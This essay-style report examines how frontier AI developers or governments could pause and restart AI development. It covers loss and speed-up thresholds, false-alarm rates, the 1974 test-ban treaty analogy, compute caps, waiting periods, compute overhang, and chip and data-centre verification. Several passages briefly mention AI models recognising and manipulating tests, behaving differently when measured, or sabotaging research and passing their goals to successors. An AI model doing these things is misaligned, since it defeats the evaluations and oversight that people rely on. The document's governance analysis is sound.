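Outsiders cannot weigh that evidence themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. If B had to halt because of a finding about A, B would want to see the evidence that A would least want to share.

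### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI published a different measure on November 22. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model divides text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. If it always assigned the right token a probability of one half, its loss would be about 0.69. Perplexity expresses the same result on another scale.

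Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for loss as a common measure across companies. He proposes that each company adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a particular milestone. This is a stop threshold, although OpenAI has not put a number on it.

Loss has the advantage that it does not saturate the way a list of tasks does. Evaluators can also measure it before a model learns to act as an assistant, when the model is probably less able to recognise a test and manipulate the result.

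*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unpublished sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If loss was measured using natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose by about 2 percent a year before that date and 17 percent a year after it.

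gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, has a less alarming explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A backlog like that would produce a steep fall in loss for a while even if AI had done none of the research. gw does not claim to know that this happened but thinks METR should have included it. It seems a strong objection to reading the sevenfold figure as a lasting change of pace.

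The measurement has problems too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

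Measuring loss per token would cause more trouble if A and B shared a limit. Suppose A's model divides a text of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and has an average loss of 1.0 per token, while B's divides it into 200 tokens and has an average loss of 1.2. A's model has the lower loss per token, but its total loss is 250 and B's is 240, so B's model predicts the text better. The companies could fix this by measuring loss per character on a common secret text.

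The larger problem is that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, so a limit on loss would have treated the two models the same.

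On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but warned that it has drawbacks as a limit. Under such a limit, companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

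The day after, METR suggested why OpenAI's loss shows a sharp break while two capability indexes do not. Its hypothesis, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers. If so, a model could be much better at predicting text without scoring much higher on tests that reward long reasoning.

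The table compares these estimates with the twofold threshold in Anthropic's policy and the fivefold threshold in OpenAI's. It shows only whether each estimate exceeds those numbers, not whether it meets the further conditions in both policies.

| Estimate | Speed-up | Over a twofold line? | Over a fivefold line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Cannot tell | No |
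| METR, with other developers' models | 1.4 | No | No |
| dprkay's refit | 1.63, after a jump | No | No |
| Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's loss | 7.1 | Yes | Yes |

### Half the stops could be mistakes

Suppose evaluators have a test that catches 90 percent of the models over the threshold and wrongly flags 5 percent of those under it, and that one model in twenty is over. Out of 2,000 models, 100 are over the threshold, and the test catches 90 of them. The other 1,900 are under it, and the test flags 95 of them. So the evaluators order 185 stops, and 95 of those, or 51 percent, are false alarms.

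The test is rarely wrong about any one model, but so many more models are below the threshold than above it that the false alarms outnumber the models that have actually crossed it. A and B can reduce the false alarms by requiring a second test with the same error rates to confirm the result before they stop.

| Rule for stopping | Models over the line that it stops, out of 100 | Models under the line that it stops, out of 1,900 | False alarms as a share of stops |
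|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 90 | 95 | 51% |
| Two independent tests, both positive | 81 | About 5 | 6% |
| Two tests, both positive, with half the false alarms from a shared cause | 81 | About 50 | 38% |

With independent tests, false alarms almost disappear, but the evaluators miss 19 of the models over the line instead of 10. The last row shows the result when the tests share a flaw. If half the first test's false alarms occur because answers leaked into the models' training data, a second test that draws on the same leaked material will repeat those errors and remove only the others. The second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as company records of how much research the model has done.

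As models improve, more of them cross the line. If half of all models are over it, only about 5 percent of the stops triggered by a single test with the same error rates are false alarms. But nearly 10 percent of the models the test clears are over the line, compared with about half a percent before. A and B should therefore worry most about false alarms while the threshold is far off, and about missed models once it is close.

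### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union once had to enforce a numerical limit that neither could measure well. In July 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both said they would respect the limit from 1976, although they did not ratify the treaty until 1990.

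The United States and the Soviet Union each estimated the yields of the other's nuclear tests from distant seismometers. Scientists measured the magnitude of the shock and used a formula to convert it into kilotons. The Americans knew the formula for their own site in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy. The colder, older rock beneath the main Soviet site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves much better. Applying the Nevada formula there would have made a Soviet test seem about three times its true size.

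American officials adjusted their estimates of the size of Soviet tests to account for the rock, but disagreed about how large the adjustment should be. From 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit, and Soviet officials accused the Americans of exceeding it too. Many seismologists thought the Soviet tests complied with the treaty. In 1986 the CIA changed its method, which lowered its estimates.

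In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union ran a joint experiment to improve how they measured the yield of nuclear tests. Each exploded a device at its own site, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in September, while the other's scientists measured it from close by. The American method used a cable in a hole near the device. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed of the crushing showed the yield. Both sides also recorded the explosions on distant seismometers, so they could compare those readings with the on-site measurements. In 1990 they agreed on detailed rules for measuring large tests on site, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force that December.

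A and B could calibrate their tests in a similar way, with each letting the same evaluators examine an older model whose research ability its staff knew well from daily use. If the test consistently scored A's models five points too low, both companies would find out before a halt depended on it. As part of the treaty, the two governments also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because designers could not predict a yield exactly. A and B could adopt a similar allowance, since developers cannot predict exactly how capable a new model will be.

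The rock at a test site stays the same for decades, though, while A and B would have to recalibrate with every generation of models. A bomb also explodes with the same force whether or not anyone is measuring it, but A and B cannot assume that an AI model will behave the same way in a test as it does in actual use.

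## What would have to stop, and what would let it restart?

Under the invented rule, a halt would require A and B to end training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and A to stop using its 33-task model for AI research. But A could still train that model further in runs of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its researchers could go back to the previous model, which might complete 28 of the tasks. A could have a 40-task model within the year without breaking the rule.

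### Six activities a stop could cover

A stop could halt a model's pretraining, later training, use inside the company, or public release, or it could halt related research.

| What halts | What continues | How progress could leak through |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Later training, research, sales | Companies improve the models they have and save better methods for the next large run |
| Later training | Research, and use of existing models | Better tools and longer reasoning get more out of an unchanged model |
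| Internal use of a new model | Training, testing, sales | Staff use the previous model, which may be only slightly weaker |
| Any use of AI for AI research | Research by people, and AI in other work | Staff pass off AI research as ordinary programming |
| Public release | All work inside the company | The company's own research speeds up out of public view |
| Publication of research | The research itself | Staff change jobs, and rivals steal or rediscover the results |

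The narrowest proposals would halt only the largest training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training above a compute threshold. Experts would lower the threshold whenever a new model matched an older one's performance with less compute. This would keep the threshold up to date, but a developer could still improve its existing models through research and smaller training runs.

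A broader stop needs a definition of which work makes AI more capable. Larsen and Dean include experiments on algorithms and data, the production of training data, training itself, and any internal use of models for these purposes, even when the work also improves safety. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for this work and 19 percent to serve customers. A ban on new releases would not restrict the 64 percent.

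Lifland (2026) warns in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could move forbidden work to computers nobody is monitoring. This could happen whatever the stop covers, so even a rule about who may use a model depends on knowing what the company's chips are doing.

### All compute to customers

In August 2026, AI Futures Project published several designs for slowing US companies, including the monthly risk ceiling and three that are easier to measure.

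The simplest option requires companies to use their compute only to serve outside customers and to leave any spare chips idle. The project thinks the US government could impose this almost immediately, but sees it as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume. It admits that companies might stockpile training data, and that people would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

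The rule would also halt any safety research that needs compute, a serious drawback in a pause meant to give that research time. The project would like to exempt safety work, but expects regulators to struggle to tell it apart from capabilities work.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The second design reserves at least 70 percent for customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capabilities.

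Publishing the research done with safety compute is meant to spare auditors from deciding what counts as safety. If A used its safety compute to look for a better training method, B would get the result at A's expense. The project would start with a safety share of about 5 percent, small enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raise the share once the arrangement was producing safety research without much progress in capabilities. However, A would not want to run published experiments on its production code, so the research might be less relevant to the models that matter most.

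The customers' share can also end up contributing to A's training. An outside firm could use A's model to generate training data and sell it to A, or A could train on records of its customers' conversations. The project would therefore have companies agree to do neither.

The project assumes in its modelling that safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. That brings the effective share for capabilities to 10 percent, compared with 64 percent in Larsen and Dean's example. But because the cap is a percentage, the compute it allows grows with the company's total.

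The extra safety compute may not have to come from capability research, according to another economic model. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) finds that taking it from customers, with the largest transfers at the start, could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any new capability. Also cutting capability research improved on this by less than one percentage point, even under the best rule tested. This is a reason to care about what companies do with compute as well as how fast they develop AI, but the result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

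### Only models nine months old

Under the third design, a company could train new models but would have to wait before using them to build the next ones. A model could assist AI research only after a minimum delay from the end of its training, which the project's best guess puts at nine months.

At the recent pace, models improve a lot in nine months. The length of task that Anthropic's models can complete grew 180-fold in two years. If that growth was steady, the newest model could complete tasks about seven times as long as a nine-month-old model could, or twelve hours instead of less than two.

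The rule also delays when an AI system could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its goals. Companies would probably sell new models before using them for research, the reverse of what they do now, so the public would see new capabilities earlier. The rule places little burden on companies if AI research never speeds up much, so sceptics of a speed-up might accept it.

Auditors would have to judge whether a model was doing AI research, and the project thinks they could learn to make that judgment. The project would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

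In the project's modelling, the age rule allows faster progress than the minimum shares while models are relatively weak, and slower progress once they are strong. The project considers this an advantage of the rule. It acknowledges that fixed shares gain most of their extra time at low capability levels, and it would prefer to have that time later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can do more of the safety research.

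In August, the project advised governments to choose either the minimum shares or the age rule. By November, in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly preferred a cap on research compute to an age rule, but thought combining them would be ideal. A cap takes effect immediately, while an age rule does more in the long run.

A California bill introduced in December 2026, SB 27, would combine them from April 2027. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its waiting period would start from the last change to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so further training would restart it. Lifland and colleagues hope the bill passes and have advised one of its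 sponsoring organisations.

The more research speed depends on compute, the more a compute cap would slow research. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the figure below half, because a company whose researchers produce more ideas will also buy more compute to test them. In Tadepalli's formula, the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If research labour did not change, cutting research compute from 64 to 10 percent of the total would therefore reduce the pace to about 43 percent of its previous level. The real reduction would probably be larger, because the AI systems that supply much of the labour also run on chips.

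### Anthropic's fourteen days

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors. He proposes that the law require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

Amodei, quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), argues that even a 14-day delay prevents the "tightest version" of the loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next. The delay also gives researchers time to study the new model before it contributes to its successor.

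Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait absurdly short and imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Six such waits would total 84 days. The actual delay would be shorter, because research would continue during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Allowing for this, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days.

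Lifland gets similar results for a slightly earlier milestone, the automation of nearly all white-collar work. A 14-day wait would delay it by about four weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently confirm each other. Still, they make it doubtful that this rule alone could provide the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

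The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the waiting period only when a company releases the model to the public. According to AdamYedidia's *Dwarkesh on public model release* (2026), Patel reasons that a model too risky for customers is certainly too risky for building its successor. Anthropic has paused general releases of its new frontier models, so under Patel's version it could not use those models to improve future ones until it had released them and the waiting period had passed.

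Anthropic also moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Lifland estimates that this gains only two or three days, but the estimate doesn't account for how the company used the time. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to safety and security work. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). These are the company's own figures, and they do not show how serious the problems were, but they suggest that a short delay can be useful even if it barely slows AI progress.

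Anthropic controls how each measure begins and ends, and none of them binds OpenAI or Google. Completing a new frontier model triggers the waiting period, but Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and whether to continue the experiment. No incident or test result triggered the pretraining delay. Amodei says that Anthropic acted in advance to hold itself to a higher standard, and that it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The release pause lasts until Anthropic judges that its misuse classifiers are good enough.

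### Ways to end a halt

A company that halts alone can resume whenever it likes. A joint halt needs agreed terms for restarting, because it preserves the leading company's advantage and so gives that company less reason than its competitors to end the halt.

Finke uses four criteria to compare possible terms for an international limit on training compute that binds China and the members of NATO. *Accuracy* means the condition is met when, and only when, the danger has fallen. *Verifiability* means everyone can tell whether it has been met. *Sovereignty* is how much freedom each country keeps, and *precedent* is how well similar terms have worked in earlier treaties.

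| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
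| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress in preparedness is the only condition that Finke rates high for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes a safety experiment in which people spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. Nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If the restart condition had been that nobody could succeed on all ten, work could have resumed after the first test but not after the second.

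A and B could ask a council of experts to decide instead. They would have to agree on what to ask it, and "Is it safe?" is too vague. Finke suggests asking whether catastrophe over, say, the next 25 years would be substantially less likely if the agreement continued. But governments might not accept the answer, since some worry most about rogue AI and others about unemployment, and they may tolerate different levels of risk.

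A restart condition based on incidents is easier to check, but one database recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, so the condition would need to set a minimum severity. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could also cause an incident deliberately. A year without serious accidents under a halt would be little evidence of how stronger models would behave after it.

On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of condition, "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, which would suit a gradual restart, but they did not say what the first limit would be or who would raise it.

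### What START shows about ending an agreement

None of the treaties in Finke's survey ends automatically once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set a time limit or explain how a dissatisfied country may leave.

Finke considers START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, perhaps the closest precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1991 to reduce the weapons that could deliver nuclear warheads. It was set to last 15 years, after which they could agree to extend it by five. Either country could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. The Soviet Union collapsed later that year, but the treaty survived because successor states took on the Soviet obligations.

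New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, had a ten-year term and could be extended by up to five years. The two countries extended it for the full five, but Russia suspended its participation before the extension ended, accusing the United States of breaking the treaty. The treaty has since expired, although both countries still have large nuclear arsenals.

A fixed term can therefore keep an agreement in force through great political change, but it can also end the agreement while the danger remains. A country may also stop cooperating without formally withdrawing. A and B should decide in advance what one company may do if the other suspends inspections but says it is still observing the halt.

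Finke recommends that the agreement initially last five years, during which a new organisation would write the restart conditions. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If governments could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end. This follows the example of the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first agreed to study the problem and left binding limits for later. Finke's agreement would differ by limiting AI from the start and postponing only the restart conditions.

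Five years is too long for a halt that binds only American companies. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so the invented rule's twelve-month limit is roughly the longest A and B could wait without losing their lead.

A country could leave Finke's agreement early on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose this period because builders have completed a frontier data centre in about four months, and members would need time to respond if an outsider began to build one. But a member that already has the chips can spend the four months preparing a training run and start it on the day its obligations end. The other members would have warning, but may not have enough time to prevent the run.

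Whether the halt ends or continues by default matters as much as the length of its term. Under the invented rule, the halt lapses after twelve months unless the panel renews it. B's two members need only one more vote to block renewal, so the chair will probably decide. If the halt instead continued until three members voted to end it, the chair could side with A and keep B in second place. One compromise would be to let the halt lapse by default but require a fresh safety case for each new model, so that development would still be restricted after the halt ended.

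### Chips pile up during a halt

Chip factories keep running when AI training stops. If companies continue buying chips during a halt, they will have much more compute when training resumes, and AI may then improve unusually fast. Researchers call this accumulated capacity a compute overhang.

The economic model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* allows a rough estimate of the effect. In its main scenario, a company's compute doubles every six months, and at full speed the company needs 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts, as in AI Futures Project's scenario. Suppose the company halts for a year at the start, then resumes with four times as much compute, half of it on capability research as before. If the extra compute doubles the speed of research, the equations give about 11 months for the same progress instead of 18. The halt would delay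 the final result by only five months and shorten the most dangerous period by more than a third.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume in a worse position. Overhang is one way this could happen, because it would leave people less time to notice and correct mistakes after the restart.

The usual reply is that the company still reaches each level of capability later than it would have without a halt, and has had an extra year for safety research. This is convincing if the research done during the halt is useful for stronger models, but less so if researchers can't study those models until they exist, because the time they lose after the restart may then be more useful than the time they gained before it.

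Drafters can avoid much of the problem by limiting research after the halt. In the same model, a company that starts a year late can follow its original 18-month path with one-eighth of its compute instead of half, because its total has quadrupled. If the restart terms hold research to one-eighth, the company reaches every milestone exactly twelve months late, and the three-eighths it would otherwise have used for research can go to safety research or customers. After a two-year halt, the equivalent share would be one thirty-second. The restart terms should therefore limit total research compute, or reduce the permitted share as the stock of chips grows.

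Finke prefers to raise the training limit in several small steps, which would also spread out the jump. The parties could check each new generation of models before allowing the next increase.

These remedies fail if the agreement collapses, because nobody would enforce the limits. AI Futures Project compares unused compute to dry tinder and thinks the danger is greater under an international agreement, which could last for years and then end suddenly. For that case, it has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", which would threaten both sides with the loss of their chips. A larger stock of chips would also leave rivals less time to respond to cheating, a problem that *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines.

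Limiting chip production is a less drastic option, and Al Ramiah and colleagues include production caps in their plan. Fewer new chips would mean less overhang even if the agreement failed. But the chips used to train AI also run existing AI services, so a strict cap would make those services scarcer and more expensive throughout the halt. A cap also wouldn't prevent algorithmic improvements, which can accumulate during a halt just as chips do.

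## How could rivals check that the others have stopped?

If B announces that it has halted, A will want evidence for three claims before it leaves its own chips idle: that B has declared all the chips it could use for large-scale AI work, that those chips are being used only for permitted work, and that nobody is continuing forbidden research for B somewhere else.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey ways to check a rival's claim that it has stopped. Their main example is an agreement between the United States and China, so they assume that a cheater has a state's money and spies. A company deceiving another company would have far less of both. In November 2024 they judged that most methods needed years of research, but that inspectors with enough physical access could often manage without the technology still to be developed.

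### Has B declared all its chips?

Inspectors can start where AI chips are made. US companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and TSMC manufactures almost all of them in a couple of plants, according to the MIRI Technical Governance Team. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch the smallest circuits, and three companies dominate the market for fast memory. Because there are so few suppliers, inspectors could follow each batch of chips to its buyers and compare the sales with what they find in data centres.

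The comparison has to be very accurate. Suppose sellers delivered a million H100s to a country, inspectors count 970,000, and owners can document that they scrapped 10,000. The missing 20,000 are 2 percent of the total and might be a clerical error. But if each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in six days. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore rejects plans that track only new chips. The danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, so old chips will still matter even though new ones will soon outnumber them.

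Chip sales records contain commercially sensitive information about who bought what, but they don't show how a company trains its models. The method is only partly ready because there is no global registry and chips sold years ago may have new owners.

Data centre inspection could begin immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. They would see the hardware and how it is connected but would not need to see any code.

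Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. To look for others, governments can use satellite images and electricity data. Including servers and cooling, 100,000 H100s draw roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes, and the substations and cooling equipment are easy to see from above. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, distinguishes unilateral methods from bilateral ones. Satellite monitoring is unilateral because the country being watched does not have to consent, but it reveals almost nothing about the work inside. It works today for very large sites but is much less reliable for small ones, so Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres.

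Chips could also report their locations. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within five milliseconds must come from a chip less than about 500 kilometres away. A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. Several servers can narrow down the location without revealing anything else to the inspector. The method was not ready in 2024 because chips did not protect the key well enough.

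### What are the declared chips doing?

Inspectors can audit how a data centre used its chips. The operator logs what the chips did, inspectors confirm as much of the log as they can, and the operator has to show that the unconfirmed hours of chip use are too few to have allowed a violation.

Suppose B declares 100,000 H100s. They provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses about 2.8 million of them. To rule out such a run within the month, inspectors have to account for more than 96 percent of the hours. Over a year the chips provide 876 million hours, so inspectors have to account for 99.7 percent to rule out one run spread across the year.

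An inspector can confirm a log entry by re-running part of the work and comparing the results. Random sampling makes this practical. If B divides its monthly log into 1,000 equal parts and 40 are false, an inspector who re-runs 75 at random has about a 96 percent chance of catching at least one, assuming that re-running a false part always exposes it. The inspector also needs B's code and data, so the re-runs would have to happen in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order".

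Inspectors could also try to recognise training from the outside, for instance by how much power the chips use. This would reveal much less sensitive information, but it would probably be unreliable against a state trying to disguise the work. It would work better if inspectors briefly had access to the code and could record what each kind of work looks like from the outside.

Limiting the connections between groups of chips seems more promising. When many chips train a model together, they constantly exchange corrections to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, one full exchange is two terabytes. Over a link that carries one megabyte a second, that would take 23 days, and training needs many thousands of exchanges. The same link could carry about 250,000 tokens a second, which is plenty for answering customers. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips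 with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. One such group of H100s would need about two and a half years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Scher and Thiergart think operators could set this up with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would need physical access but wouldn't need to see any code.

Features built into the hardware could eventually replace some of the inspectors. One design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor can save a snapshot of the chip's memory, compare it with the declared work, and report only whether they match. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Nearly two years later, *The People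 Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a small group of engineers still developing verification technology for data centres.

Most of these checks target large training runs, but the invented rule also forbids A from using its 33-task model for AI research. A chip runs a model in much the same way whether the model is helping a customer or designing an experiment for A's next model. B could therefore count every chip A owns and limit every connection without learning whether A had obeyed this part of the rule. To find out, someone would have to look at what A's staff ask the model to do.

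### Training spread over many small sites

Developers are getting better at training one model across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run, so inspectors have to monitor smaller sites as well as the largest ones. A million chips would fill ten sites of 100,000 or 200 sites of 5,000, and monitoring the 200 sites would take twenty times as many visits, cameras and guards.

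Countries could reduce this burden by moving their chips into a few monitored facilities. Tracking chips instead of buildings would also help, because a chip missing from the records is a warning sign wherever it is. Limiting the speed of each site's outside connections would help too, although the limit would have to fall as developers learned to train with less communication. With all three measures in place, small sites would make verification more expensive but probably not impossible. Without a reliable count of the chips, the other two measures would cover only the sites that inspectors already knew about.

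### Is forbidden research going on elsewhere?

Better algorithms are harder to control than chips, because a few people with modest computers can sometimes discover them. Inspectors would have to rely mostly on what people tell them and what spies find out.

MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this kind of research. Inspectors could interview them about their work, as nuclear inspectors interview scientists. Whistleblower schemes would protect people who came forward without being asked. Scher and Thiergart expect both methods to be effective against many kinds of violation, and both could start now. However, both could expose legitimate secrets, because an employee who knows about a violation usually knows such secrets too.

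Whistleblowers are much more likely to expose a large project than a small one. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it that year is 13 percent with 200 people (0.99²⁰⁰) and 82 percent with 20. As AI does more of the research, projects will need fewer people, and whistleblowing will become a less reliable check.

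National intelligence agencies can use satellites, intercepted messages and informants to look for undeclared research. In their 1972 arms control treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites. These methods already work, but a government often cannot publish what it knows without exposing how it found out. If the United States accused a Chinese laboratory and withheld the evidence, China could plausibly call the accusation a pretext.

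Inspectors can also look for evidence in the training runs that the agreement permits. If a company uses an unfamiliar algorithm in an approved run, someone must have done the research to develop it.

Effective research restrictions would also keep chip monitoring useful for longer. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside monitored facilities. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the rate MIRI cites, that limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year to give the same protection, and to less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which MIRI doubts is possible and considers wrong in any case.

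MIRI replies that governments have restricted research before, on nuclear and chemical weapons, and that the ban could be narrow. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a government with a nuclear weapon design still needed uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can look for, while a better training algorithm can be useful on chips its owner already has. The ban would probably still slow progress a great deal, because most researchers would not risk arrest and could no longer publish or share their results.

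The table compares the methods. Its readiness judgements rely heavily on Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024, and some of the technology may have advanced since.

| Method | What it can detect | What the inspector learns | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Chips missing from a declaration | Customers and quantities | Partly; there is no global registry |
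| Data centre inspection | Undeclared or removed chips at a known site | Hardware and layout | Yes, if the owner grants access |
| Power and satellite monitoring | Large undeclared sites | Almost nothing about the work | Yes for large sites, poorly for small ones |
| Location reports from chips | Chips that have moved | Approximate location | No; chips need better protection against tampering |
| Re-running logged work | False entries in a log | Code and data, unless a trusted facility protects them | No |
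| Limits on connections | Prevents chips in separate groups from training together | Very little | Nearly; needs minor changes and physical access |
| Secure processors beside chips | Work that differs from the declaration | Little, if the design is secure | No |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and forbidden research | Whatever the person knows | Yes, better for large projects |
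| National intelligence | Hidden sites and research | Unpredictable | Yes, but hard to prove to others |

### MIRI's draft treaty as one system

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 combines most of these methods, so that each covers some of what the others miss. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an Executive Council, which could later add members, and a technical body would coordinate restrictions and inspections. Each of the two countries could also verify compliance by its own means, because MIRI assumes that neither would trust the word of the other or of anyone else.

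Members would first locate existing chips, using sales records, mandatory reporting, power data, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence. MIRI doubts that voluntary declarations would be enough, because each government would suspect the other of leaving some chips out. Every country would then move its chips into monitored facilities on its own territory. Inspectors would have continuing physical access at first, but they could visit less often once secure hardware could do some of their work. Supervisors would also track new chips from the factory, and monitoring would prevent outsiders from renting the coalition's chips for forbidden training.

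The treaty would cap training compute and restrict research that could improve algorithms or undermine verification. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, selected organisations would have embedded auditors, and whistleblowers could claim asylum. The restrictions would also apply to people abroad. A company could not evade them by moving its laboratory outside the coalition, because its home government would make it illegal to fund, host, teach or equip the research anywhere.

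If an engineer reported that a company was running 5,000 undeclared chips, officials in other member countries could compare the report with sales records and power data, and demand an inspection within 24 hours. Sales records alone might show only that some chips were missing, while the engineer might know which building they were in but have no proof. Together, the records and the report would tell inspectors where to look and how many chips to look for.

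Countries outside the coalition would lose access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer members would help pay for monitoring. A country that left would have to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters.

MIRI proposes to introduce the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. Governments would then develop verification methods and gradually accept firmer commitments. Arms control has often worked this way, and a staged approach would let inspectors find mistakes in their methods before a halt depended on them. But MIRI argues that with every year of delay, more chips spread and secret state facilities become more likely. If the early stages take five years, the final agreement may need much more intrusive monitoring than MIRI designed.

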